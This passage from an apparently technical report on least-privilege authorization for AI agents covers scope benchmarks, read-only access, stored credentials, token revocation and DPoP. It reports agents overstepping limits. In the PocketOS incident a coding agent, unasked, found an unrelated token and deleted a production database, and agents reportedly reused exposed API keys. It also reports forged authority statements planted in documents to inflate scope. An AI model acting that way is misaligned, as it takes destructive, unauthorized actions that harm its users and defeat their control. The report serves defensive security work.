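| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

With labels alone, agents often tried more of the standard tools first but still switched to a stronger one. The instruction also told agents to retry, which the scenarios required. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of tasks without a stronger tool, up from 18.8%. Labels giving each tool's response time did not help any model, so the benefit came from the information about privilege.

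In OverAct, prompts that sounded similar had very different effects. The average ratio without any of them was 1.72.

| Prompt | Scope inflation ratio | Necessary tools called |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the tools on this exact list | 0.96 | 95% |
| If the request is ambiguous, ask a question first | 1.09 | 74% |
| Access the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% |
| Do only what the user explicitly requested | 1.42 | 89% |
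| Restate the request, then do only that | 1.74 | 96% |

Listing exactly the tools a request needed worked almost perfectly, although nothing enforced the list. But whoever writes the list has to know which tools those are. When Zhang and colleagues added unnecessary tools to it, models used more of them, roughly in proportion to the number added. Asking a question lowered the completion figure partly because the benchmark never supplied an answer.

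Zhang and colleagues also tested SelfAudit, a method that needs no such list. The agent plans its calls, justifies each one from the words of the request, and removes those it cannot justify. On moderate and vague requests, SelfAudit lowered the ratio from 2.28 to 1.68, but the share of necessary tools called also fell, from 94% to 89%. Justifying the calls without removing any raised the ratio to 2.42.

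A second task in FORTIS tested whether models stay within written limits. Li and colleagues assigned the model a skill, showed it the skill's full document, including what the skill does not allow, and asked it to choose from all the tools in that domain. The ten models failed on 45.2–66.6% of 1,543 requests, most often when a broader tool needed fewer details or when the request was close to the skill's limit.

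Some of these failures stay within the written limits. The benchmark counts any tool outside its reference set as over-privileged, even a harmless extra one at the same level. In the shopping domain, no model matched the reference set on more than 2.2% of requests, while in the email domain models matched it on 29.6–55.0%. The low shopping scores across all models suggest that the reference sets there were hard to infer from the documents.

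### Instructions compared with enforced permissions

Li and colleagues conclude that a model's reading of its instructions cannot replace enforcement outside the model. FORTIS alone is weak support for this, because it neither enforced any limits nor told the models to prefer less privilege. The other benchmarks provide better evidence. Instructions often helped a great deal, but some models continued to overstep, and even a low rate adds up. If an agent has probability p of overstepping on each task, and the tasks are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in n tasks is

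1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

GPT-5.2's best result was 2.4%. At that rate, the probability of at least one occurrence in 100 tasks is about 91%. Ordinary tasks have fewer errors than the benchmark tasks, so the true rate may be much lower, but an operator would have to measure it. If the service refuses a credential for an operation, the model can't use that credential to perform the operation, however often it tries.

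Attackers also look for cases where instructions fail. When Siu and colleagues planted false statements of authority in documents, models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false scope grants. The forgeries were simple, and an attacker who adapted them to a particular model might succeed more often.

Siu and colleagues also estimated what enforcement would add by taking the runs in which models had both kinds of information and counting every unauthorized call as blocked. The share of pairs with both halves correct rose from 49.3% to 62.9%. It rose no further because blocking calls cannot make a model complete an authorized task. The estimate assumes that the check is always right. Looking up the session's scopes is enough for two of the three kinds of pair. For the memo from an outsider, the system would have to trace the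 call to the text that led to it, and an ordinary OAuth scope does not contain that information.

None of the benchmarks compares instructions with enforcement on real services, where the rules may be incomplete and an agent may respond to blocked calls by trying other methods. Enforcement depends on someone setting the right limits, as the exact lists in OverAct did. Anyone who can write such a list for the prompt could usually enforce it by withholding the other tools. Instructions are most useful for choices that the permissions leave open, such as which event to change when a calendar token allows changes to all of them.

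## Whether read-only access prevents changes

Withholding write permission is the simplest limit a service can enforce without relying on the model's judgement. But "read-only" can describe the HTTP method of a request, the scope of a token or the label on a tool, and different parties control each.

| Where "read-only" applies | Example | Who decides what counts as reading | Who blocks everything else |
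|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP method | The agent may send only GET requests | The developers of each service it contacts | A filter between the agent and the web |
| Scope | The agent's token permits only viewing events | The service that accepts the token | The same service |
| Tool label | A tool server marks a tool as read-only | The tool server's developers | The host application, if it uses the label |

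An agent can be read-only in one of these senses but not in another. Zhu and colleagues examined chatbot connectors whose tools could only read, but some of the tokens behind those tools also allowed writing. In 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had left messages for one another on public wikis, although researchers believed the agents had permission only to read the web.

### Safe methods in HTTP

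Every HTTP request has a method, which indicates what the client wants to do. A client uses GET to request a copy of whatever is at an address, HEAD to request details about it without the content, and OPTIONS to find out what kinds of request the address supports. It uses PUT to replace what is at the address, PATCH to change part of it, and DELETE to remove it. A POST might publish a message, create a record or run a search, because the current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, 2022), lets each service process the contents of a POST by its own rules.

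The HTTP standard classifies GET, HEAD and OPTIONS as safe methods. Infusionsoft's *HTTP Methods* describes safe methods as essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. The previous version of the standard, quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, adds that reasonable use of a safe method should not cause harm or loss of property. Safety differs from idempotence, which means that repeating a request has the same effect as sending it once. DELETE is idempotent but not safe, because deleting a calendar event changes the calendar, but repeating the request changes nothing further.

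These definitions cover what the client requests, but the server may do something else. In a message to the HTTP working group, Rose (2017) pointed out that the standard does not hold a client accountable for effects it did not request, presumably because the client cannot know what the server is doing. Under this rule, if an agent sends a GET request and the service deletes a file in response, the service's developers are at fault, but the user has still lost the file.

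Most side effects of reading are minor, such as a new line in a server's log or a higher count of page views, but some affect other people. In a 2005 online discussion, a developer described systems that lock a record whenever someone opens it to edit it, so that nobody else can edit it at the same time. An agent that opened every record in such a system to write a summary could prevent everyone else from editing them, without changing any of their contents itself.

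An outsider cannot tell from an address what a request will do. As Fielding explains, the address may correspond to a stored file, a view of several database records or a program that runs whenever a request arrives, and only the server needs to know which. A service's developers are therefore responsible for making GET requests safe, and a filter that checks for GET cannot confirm that they have done so.

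### The Google Web Accelerator

A GET request can change data, as the software company 37signals found in 2005. Google had just released Web Accelerator, a program that worked with a user's browser and fetched linked pages in advance so that they would load faster if the user clicked. Customers soon told 37signals that their pages in Backpack, its online organiser, were disappearing. *Google Web Accelerator* (Signal v. Noise, 2005), a post on the company's blog, explains that Backpack's pages contained ordinary links for deleting things, and that following a link sends a GET request. When the accelerator followed those links, Backpack carried out the deletions.

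Backpack asked users to confirm deletions, but the prompt was JavaScript that ran in the browser when a person clicked the link. The accelerator requested the link's address directly, so the prompt never appeared. In the comments, one user reported that the accelerator had deleted important sales leads from a company database, and another reported being unable to use web mail because the accelerator kept following the sign-out link.

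Search engines had followed links automatically for years, but they had no passwords. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals argued in the comments that developers had come to consider pages behind a login safe from automated visitors. The accelerator ended that protection because it worked through the user's browser, where the user had already signed in. An agent similarly has a user's credentials and can follow links without a person deciding on each one.

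Developers disagreed about who was at fault. Some said 37signals had broken the HTTP standard. Under the version in force, GET "SHOULD NOT" take any action other than retrieval, and Willison (2005) responded in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* with the standards' definition of that phrase. Hansson spelled out the argument that "should not" permits exceptions for good reasons, and said many developers had considered a login a good enough reason.

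37signals protected Backpack by refusing requests labeled as prefetches. This worked because the accelerator labeled its requests this way, which an agent might not do. When the company complained about automated visitors again that October, a Google employee replied on the blog ImperialViolet (2005) that links must not change data, because some crawler will eventually follow them. The employee recalled that Google's crawler had emptied an early wiki-like site that had a "Delete this page" link on every page, and believed that Google had recovered the content for the site's owner from its own copies.

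These accounts are anecdotes and don't show how many services now change data in response to GET. But the standard still defines safety by what the client asks for, so an agent that follows links with a user's credentials also depends on services handling GET requests without changing data.

### Filters that allow only safe methods

Some agent products let an operator restrict the HTTP methods an agent can use. One is OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which can run tasks on OpenAI's servers. According to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the scripts that set up a task's environment have full internet access, but the agent has none by default. An operator who turns on access for the agent can limit it to a list of domains and block every method except GET, HEAD and OPTIONS.

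OpenAI gives an example of an attack this setting would stop. A user asks Codex to fix a reported bug, and the bug report contains a hidden instruction to run a command that sends part of the project's history to an attacker. The setting would block the command because it uses POST. A list of allowed domains that excluded the attacker's server would also block it.

The method filter and the domain list work better together. With the method filter alone, the operator depends on the developers of every site on the web to keep GET requests read-only. Adding the domain list limits this dependence to the developers of the listed services. But OpenAI's preset list of common software sources has about 70 entries, including all of google.com and github.com, so an operator who uses it still relies on many developers.

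A method filter also blocks some harmless requests. A long or complicated search may not fit in an address, so many services accept searches by POST. Programs that relay a POST have to assume that it changes something (InfoQ, 2026). In June, *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) introduced QUERY as an alternative. With QUERY, a client sends content in the body, as with POST, but asks the server to process it in a safe and idempotent way. InfoQ describes QUERY as the first new standard method since PATCH in 2010.

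An operator who allowed QUERY alongside GET could let an agent run more searches without allowing POST. Codex's three-method setting, as documented in May, would block QUERY. Like GET, QUERY is meant to be read-only, but a server could still change something in response.

A method filter can therefore be wrong in both directions:

| Request | Changes data? | Filter that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS |
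|---|---|---|
| GET that returns a calendar event | No | Correctly allows it |
| GET that deletes a page | Yes | Wrongly allows it |
| POST that runs a search | No | Wrongly blocks it |
| PATCH that moves a meeting | Yes | Correctly blocks it |

A filter that wrongly blocks a search causes inconvenience, but the agent or its operator will notice the failure. When it wrongly allows a deletion, the request succeeds like any other, so the error may go unnoticed until someone finds the page missing.

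### What a read-only scope permits

The company that defines a scope usually also runs the API, so it can find out what its operations do. A scope can therefore be more accurate than a filter that sees only the method. If A(s) is again what scope s permits, and W is the set of operations that change something, the scope is truly read-only when

A(s) ∩ W = ∅.

A service's public tables give A(s), but they do not necessarily give W. An outsider has to estimate it.

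One of Xu's examples shows why the estimate matters. An agent needs to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's database service. Either of two scopes is enough, and neither scope's footprint contains the other's.

| | `cloud-platform.read-only` | `bigquery` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods permitted | 565 | 286 |
| Services reached | 27 | 10 |
| Methods counted as state-changing | 61 | 144 |

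About 11% of the read-only scope's methods count as state-changing, compared with half of the other scope's. A token that Google describes as read-only thus seems at first to be able to change data in 61 ways.

That conclusion depends on how Xu counted. Xu used the HTTP verb in Google's tables to decide whether a method changes state. Google uses POST for some calls that only read but need a request body, so Xu excluded methods whose names suggested reading. Xu did not run the remaining methods to check whether they changed anything.

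The count of write methods can be too high because a method that only reads counts as a write if it uses POST and its name does not suggest reading. It can also be too low, since a method that uses GET counts as a read even if it changes something. Some cases are borderline. For example, a search may leave a temporary result or a record of the job on the server, which changes the server's state, but few users would consider this a change to their data.

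Xu also counted every method other than GET as a write, and the share of Google pairs for which the risk measures gave conflicting rankings rose only from 28.7% to 29.3%. The broader finding therefore does not depend on how Xu excluded read-only methods. This check still relies on the HTTP verb, so it does not establish whether any of the 61 methods alters data.

Xu counted the methods for both scopes in the same way, so comparing the counts is more informative than looking at either alone. The gap between 61 and 144 makes it likely that the read-only scope permits fewer changes. Showing that it permits none would require examining the 61 methods and any GET methods that might have side effects. An operator could try them on a test account and compare the data before and after, but this would miss changes that appear later or in another service.

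The read-only scope lets an agent read from 27 services when the task involves only one, so the choice depends on whether the operator is more worried about altered data or disclosure. In 12.7% of the incomparable Google pairs, one grant permits more operations while the other permits more changes. Xu notes that few services offer a permission that limits both.

A read-only scope can permit fewer methods than an editing scope, even when it covers more services. To list account summaries in Google Analytics, an agent can use either a read-only scope that permits 73 methods across three services or an editing scope that permits 148 methods across two. The word "readonly" in a scope's name gives little indication of how much the agent can read.

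### Labels on tools

MCP lets a tool server mark each tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent or "open-world", meaning it deals with things outside a closed system. A host could use these marks to run read-only tools without interruption and ask the user before running destructive ones. The protocol defines these marks as hints, and Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) stress in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* that they are advisory.

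The tool server's developers write both the read-only hint and the code it describes. Dishonest developers can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and careless ones may add a side effect to a tool and forget to update the hint. In either case, the host receives only the hint. If it skips the confirmation step because of an untrusted server's hint, it lets that server's developers decide whether the user is asked to confirm what their own tool does.

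If a host accepts an untrusted server's hint that a tool is destructive, the worst outcome is an unnecessary question to the user. Accepting a read-only hint is riskier because the host may skip a question the user needs. A safer policy is therefore to let any server's hints add checks, but let only a trusted server's hints remove them. Even then, giving the tool server a view-only token protects the user if a label is wrong.

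Hints can be honest and still say too little. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools, which found that servers widely supply these annotations but that the annotations are too coarse to describe what a call does. For their own simulated office, Kovalenko and Redchych used four effects:

| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates from its inputs alone | Working out the date of next Friday | Skip it if the answer is known |
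| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Finding events | Do not repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct | Moving an event | Read the data first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Deleting an event, sending an email | Ask the user first |

The last two differ in their consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but its recipients may read it, and the sender cannot undo that. Moving a meeting in Google's calendar is an ordinary write if the guest-notification setting is off, but it also reaches other people if the setting is on. A single label for the whole tool cannot express this difference, because the effect depends on the arguments of the call.

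Labels can also guide a model if they are included in its input. Kovalenko and Redchych found that in their own early work the annotations often never reached the model. Their simulation instructed models to ask before any irreversible action, but an untrained small model still deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times in the main test. After training, small models did ask, but the behavior was tied to particular tool names, and much of it was lost with unfamiliar tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. Larger models may do better than the small open ones tested. The labels were also correct by design, since the same researchers wrote both the tools and the labels.

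### Reads that send data out

A correctly labelled read can still have an effect outside the agent's own system. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, sorted the 69 tools in the AgentDojo benchmark into three groups:

| Group | Tools | What the tools do |
|---|---|---|
| Local reads | 44 | Look up the user's own mail, calendar, files, chats, travel or bank data |
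| External read | 1 | Fetches a web page |
| Writes or outward actions | 24 | Change something or send something out |

The web-page tool can leak private data, although a simple division into reading and writing would group it with the 44 local reads. The tool only retrieves information, but each request sends the page's address to the site's operator, and an address can contain other information. If hostile text leads an agent to request an address that includes part of a private document, the operator receives that part even if the page does not exist. The agent needs no write permission to do this, and filtering by HTTP method will not stop it if GET is allowed.

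This risk predates AI agents. Fielding warns that a form that uses GET can put a user's sensitive information in a web address, where it doesn't belong. The standard suggests POST in some of these cases because it carries the information in the body of the request. A filter that allows only GET may therefore lead a program to put more information in addresses, where other people can more easily see it.

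Shavit used the groups to decide which calls a security check could skip. The check compared an agent's calls with a plan based on the user's request. Exempting the 44 local reads reduced false alarms and did not increase the share of attacks that got through at the harmful step. Exempting the web-page tool as well made the system less secure. A web request can read and send data in a single step, while data from a local read reaches an attacker only if another call passes it on.

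The evidence comes from replaying recorded runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Shavit assumed that a blocked agent would not try another way. In a small live test with a current agent, no attack succeeded even without the check. The results support separating local from external reads, but they do not show how much this separation would help with current agents.

Shavit sorted the tools by hand from their descriptions, and the groups apply only to AgentDojo's simulated services. A similar tool might belong to a different group elsewhere. For example, a tool that opens an email is a local read if it returns stored text, but if it also loads an image from the sender's server, the request reveals that someone has opened the message. Classifying tools for a real system therefore requires checking the requests each tool makes as well as its description.

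### One resource behind several endpoints

A service can offer several ways to change the same data. Suppose a calendar API has one endpoint for editing events and another for importing them from a file, and both can change an existing meeting. If the editing endpoint requires an edit scope but the import endpoint accepts a view scope, an agent with only the view scope can change the meeting by importing a revised copy of it.

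Let E(r) be the set of endpoints that can change a resource r. An agent with grant G can change r if

at least one endpoint in E(r) accepts G.

A strict endpoint therefore doesn't protect data that the agent can change through a more lenient one. Adding an endpoint can only increase the number of ways to change r. To keep the calendar read-only for this agent, every endpoint in E(r) has to reject the agent's attempts to change it.

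A client cannot work out E(r) from the addresses, because the HTTP standard lets each server define how addresses map to stored data. A change at one address can also affect others. Fielding gives the example of an article with one address for its current version and a separate address for each past version. Replacing the current version may also add a past version and create links between the versions. An agent without permission to write to the list of past versions could still add to it by editing the article.

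The service's developers can avoid this problem by checking permissions where the data is stored instead of writing a separate check for each endpoint. Every endpoint, including any added later, then uses the same check. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a system should check every access to every object. However, the check needs the original caller's permissions. If the import endpoint passes its work to an internal program with full access, and the database receives only that program's identity, the change will go through.

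Separate services can overlap in the same way. An agent can also reach people's inboxes through the calendar's guest notifications, which the mail service cannot block. An operator who wants to prevent an agent from contacting anyone has to look for every service that can send a message on the agent's behalf.

### When read-only access does limit changes

Read-only access prevents an agent from changing a service's data directly if several conditions hold:

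- The service itself refuses every operation that changes the data, whatever the operation's method or name, and does so at every endpoint.
- The refusal covers operations that the service adds later, so that an existing read-only token does not gain the power to write.
- The agent can't reach a stronger credential, such as one in a stored file, and none of its tool servers uses one on its behalf.
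- The agent cannot gain write permission during the task without approval from someone who understands what the new permission allows.

A method filter does not meet the first condition, because its operator does not control what the service does with a GET request. A tool label does not meet it either. Both can still reduce mistakes when the service enforces its own limit. A scope can meet the condition, but its name is not enough evidence that it does.

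The conditions are easiest to meet if the agent never contacts the live service. An operator can give it a copy of the data in a sandbox with no network access and no credentials, so that any changes it makes affect only the copy. Because the copy becomes out of date, this suits a task such as summarising last year's meetings better than one that needs today's calendar.

Preventing changes elsewhere requires further limits. An agent that can fetch any web page can send out what it reads, and may trigger an action on a site that wrongly lets GET requests make changes. The operator can remove the web tool or restrict it to a few addresses that the agent cannot alter. The agent's output also needs a limit if another program acts on it automatically, because that program may have write permission.

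A meeting agent with read-only calendar access could still wrongly tell its user that Thursday's meeting had moved to Friday. If the user passed this on to the guests, they would come on the wrong day, even though the calendar would still show Thursday.

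## Stored and long-lived tokens

An agent with a view-only calendar token can still change the calendar if it can read a token with write access elsewhere, such as in a settings file or an old script. The calendar service accepts a bearer token from whoever sends it and has no way to check which task the token was meant for.

### The union of readable credentials

Suppose the meeting agent runs on its user's laptop and can read the user's files. It has a token for this task, and two other programs have left credentials on the disk:

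| Credential | Original purpose | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Task token | Looking up a meeting | View events |
| Sync program's token | Keeping a phone's calendar up to date | View, change and delete events |
| Newsletter script's key | Sending a monthly newsletter | Send mail |

Let C be the set of credentials the agent can read, and A(c) the set of operations that credential c permits. The agent can directly call everything in

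⋃ A(c), taken over every c in C.

In this example, the agent can also change events, delete them and send mail, although the user approved only viewing. If W is again the set of operations that change something, the agent is read-only only when A(c) ∩ W = ∅ for every credential c in C. A single credential that permits writes is enough to let the agent make changes, even if the task token permits only reads. An agent with permission to read files can therefore gain write access to a web service if one of those files contains such a credential.

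The union can exceed the user's own rights, because a colleague's or company's key carries its owner's rights. An agent can also use some credentials to obtain others. A refresh token yields new access tokens, and a key to a company's password store may yield every password in it, so C has to include every credential the agent can obtain with the ones it starts with. A network filter can shrink the union, since a mail key is useless to an agent that cannot contact the mail service.

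Parkinson and colleagues leave undeclared credentials out of their estimate of an agent's effective authority, but these credentials can greatly expand it. For example, an operator might give a coding agent a token that can only read one GitHub repository. If a token of the common, broader type is also stored on the computer, the agent can use it to write to every repository that the token's owner can write to.

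### Where agents find credentials

Coding agents usually inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment. Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lists keys for logging in to other computers, GitHub tokens, cloud accounts and tokens for publishing software packages. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes how agents that run in the cloud also inherit credentials, both from files and from environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it launches. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys unencrypted in environment variables. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports an audit of a group of healthcare agents that found credentials in start-up scripts, in project folders and in configuration files that every account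 on the machine could read.

Many stored tokens are static API keys, bearer credentials that typically work until someone deletes them. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. A separate survey of public GitHub pages found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of those secrets still worked.

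Attackers have used agents to search for such credentials. In 2025, they published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, which collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines with help from AI command-line tools already installed there. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents apparently built by OpenAI had also collected API keys exposed on the public web and reused them to query an FBI site for crime statistics.

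### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers depended on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the events in this order:

1. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor. It was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for testing changes away from live data.
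2. It ran into a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services.
4. It sent Railway's API a request to delete the volume, which held the production data. Railway's API accepted the token and carried out the deletion at once.

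The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the backups seemed to be lost too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars at businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

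More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), which quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps off-site backups for disasters whether or not a customer sets up any. The deletion had made the volume's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

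Written instructions did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane confirms that the rule matched Cursor's documented instructions and the project's own. The rule referred to commands in git, which tracks versions of code, but the agent had used a web API.

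#### Two accounts of the token

Crane and Railway disagree about how much PocketOS could have limited the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, which made every token "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited access. The page for creating the token did not warn that a token for managing domains could also delete volumes. Crane adds that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known this.

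Abdelwahab replies that narrower token types existed. A Railway token could cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token could be limited to a single environment. Railway also offered OAuth with more detailed permissions, for outside apps acting on a user's behalf. The token in this case covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required.

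The two sides therefore agree that the process was unclear, and Railway's list of token types contradicts Crane's claim that no narrower token was available. Crane's complaint about operations is harder to answer, because Abdelwahab describes the account, workspace and project tokens by how much of Railway they cover and mentions no restriction on which operations they permit. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume, but if Crane needed to manage production domains, a token limited to production might still have allowed the deletion.

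*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) advises services to restrict each access token to particular resources and particular actions on them, partly to reduce the harm if the token leaks.

#### Two ways to delete a volume

A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The API deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. As with the calendar that has both an editing and an import endpoint, the safeguard on one path did not apply to requests made through the other. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had long relied on the API to carry out authenticated requests, and the API handled the agent's request the same way.

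Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to volume deletions through the API, matching the dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0288* cited the incident as the reason. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups and promised to review how it presents the different types of token.

For agents, Railway recommends its own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects to share, and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent using this server cannot go rogue holds only if the agent has no other credential. An agent connected to the server could still have found the domain token on the disk and called the API directly.

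### The life of a token

An OAuth client stores the access token and refresh token it receives when the user approves its request. Each time the access token expires, the client uses the refresh token to get a new access token, until the refresh token expires or someone revokes the client's access.

The client's access therefore does not end when an access token expires. If the meeting agent can read only a one-hour access token, it loses access within the hour, but if it can also read the refresh token, it can keep obtaining new access tokens, perhaps for months. Lodderstedt and colleagues call refresh tokens attractive targets because they represent the full access that the client received. They advise authorization servers to decide whether to issue a client a refresh token based on the risk. They also recommend that refresh tokens expire after a period without use. This cuts off a forgotten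 program, but an agent that files a report every night never reaches the limit.

Caching can also produce copies that nobody tracks. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces where a key can go after a user pastes it into a chat with an agent. The key enters the model's input, and from there it can pass into the conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory, error messages and code the agent writes. Deleting the original message leaves the other copies, so the key itself has to be disabled. For a static API key, someone has to replace it by hand. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes this manual replacement as irregular in practice.

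### How long a revoked token still works

An API can validate a self-contained access token locally because the token carries its expiry time, its permissions and the authorization server's signature. Other tokens are only references, and the API has to query the authorization server to find out what each one permits. According to *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the authorization server can respond to such a query by reporting that the token has been revoked. An API that validates tokens locally makes no query, so the authorization server has to notify it of the revocation in some other way, and OAuth had no standard for doing so.

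Suppose an authorization server issues a self-contained token that lasts 60 minutes, and the user revokes it at minute 10. The signature is still correct and the expiry time has not passed, so the API may go on accepting the token for another 50 minutes. In general, a locally validated token with lifetime L, revoked at time r, can remain usable for

L − r.

If revocation is equally likely at any point in the token's life, the average is L/2, or 30 minutes for this token.

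The next table compares designs, assuming the user also revokes the refresh token at minute 10, so the client cannot get new access tokens.

| How the API checks tokens | Longest use after revocation |
|---|---|
| Validates a 60-minute token locally | 50 minutes |
| Validates 5-minute tokens locally | 5 minutes |
| Looks tokens up, but reuses each answer for 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Looks up the token on every call | However long the revocation takes to reach every server |

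Looking up every token requires an extra request per API call and makes the API depend on the authorization server being available. Tokens that expire after five minutes avoid the lookup, but the client has to refresh them 12 times an hour. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu say the choice depends on each service's risk analysis.

An agent can do a lot in any of these windows. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even a five-minute token would have been enough if it had still been valid when the agent found it. Short lifetimes help mainly because a token left in a file will probably have expired by the time an agent finds it. If the token Crane created for domain work had expired after an hour, and no refresh token had been stored beside it, the agent probably could not have used it.

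### Revocation

The token revocation standard gives clients an address at the authorization server where they can report that they no longer need a token. It is meant for cleaning up after a user logs out or removes an app. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, who wrote the standard, say they did not generally intend it to protect against token theft.

To cut off an agent, an operator needs to revoke its refresh token. If a client revokes only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token working, and the client can use it to get a new access token. Authorization servers must support revoking refresh tokens, but for access tokens this is only a recommendation. When a server that supports both revokes a refresh token, it should also end the access tokens that came from the same approval. Operators should still assume that existing access tokens will work until they expire, unless the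 service documents otherwise.

A standard request to revoke a token must include the token and come from the client that received it. A security team that suspects an agent has read ten credentials from a laptop may not have the tokens or control the programs they belong to. Users can often withdraw an app's access through a service's settings, but only one app at a time. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for a company's security software or sign-in system to ask an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens at once and make the user sign in again. The proposal is a draft, and each service would have to adopt it.

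Revocation also depends on someone knowing that the token is a risk. Nobody at PocketOS had reason to revoke the domain token, because nobody there knew what it could do.

### Refresh-token rotation

Rotation can reveal that a refresh token was stolen, even if nobody noticed the theft. Each time a client uses a refresh token, the authorization server issues a new one and invalidates the old one. If an agent copies the sync program's refresh token and uses it, the agent receives the replacement and the sync program still has the old token. When the sync program next tries to refresh, it sends a token the server has already invalidated. The server cannot determine which client is legitimate, so it revokes the active refresh token, and the user has to approve the sync program again.

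Public clients are programs, such as desktop apps, that cannot keep a secret. For these clients, Lodderstedt and colleagues require authorization servers either to rotate refresh tokens or to tie them to a key the client holds.

Rotation limits how long misuse lasts but does not prevent it. The server detects misuse only after both parties have used the token. If the sync program runs every few minutes, this happens quickly. If the token belongs to a script that runs once a month, or to an app the user has abandoned, the agent might be able to use it for weeks or indefinitely. Access tokens that the agent has already obtained may also keep working after detection. Two copies of the same agent that share one refresh token can trigger a false detection. This gives developers a reason to prefer static keys, which rotation does not protect.

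### Proof of possession

Shorter lifetimes and rotation still leave a token that works for anyone who holds it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession*, or DPoP, removes that property by tying the token to a private key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify the process:

1. The client creates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private key.
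2. When it requests an access token, it signs a short message to prove that it has the private key. The authorization server binds the token to the matching public key.
3. For every call, the client signs a new proof. This contains the HTTP method, the address without any search terms, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token.
4. The API checks that the key in the proof matches the token, and that the method and address match the request.

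Someone who copies the token from a log or a leaked file cannot sign the proofs, so the token alone is useless. A proof copied along with it works only for the same method and address, and only briefly. For example, nobody can use a proof for viewing an event to delete it. The proof does not cover the request body, so it does not protect the new time in a request to change an event. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to protect the body on its way to the service.

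DPoP's protection depends on where the private key is stored. If Railway had bound the domain token to a key in a hardware chip, and only the domain program could use that key, the agent could not have used the token it found. If the key had been in the same folder as the token, the agent could have read both. Even with a hardware key, an agent that can run the domain program or place code inside it can make the program sign requests. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run code in the client can keep producing valid proofs as long as the client is online.

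Such an attacker can also prepare proofs for later use. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who generates future-dated proofs on a bank computer, then uses them on another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this by requiring every proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose.

DPoP also does not restrict an agent that uses its own token and key. It confirms that the expected program sent the request, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that DPoP does not prove the model chose the call for an authorized purpose. If hostile text leads the meeting agent to delete an event and the agent's token permits deletion, the client will still sign the request correctly.

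### Brokers that hold the credentials

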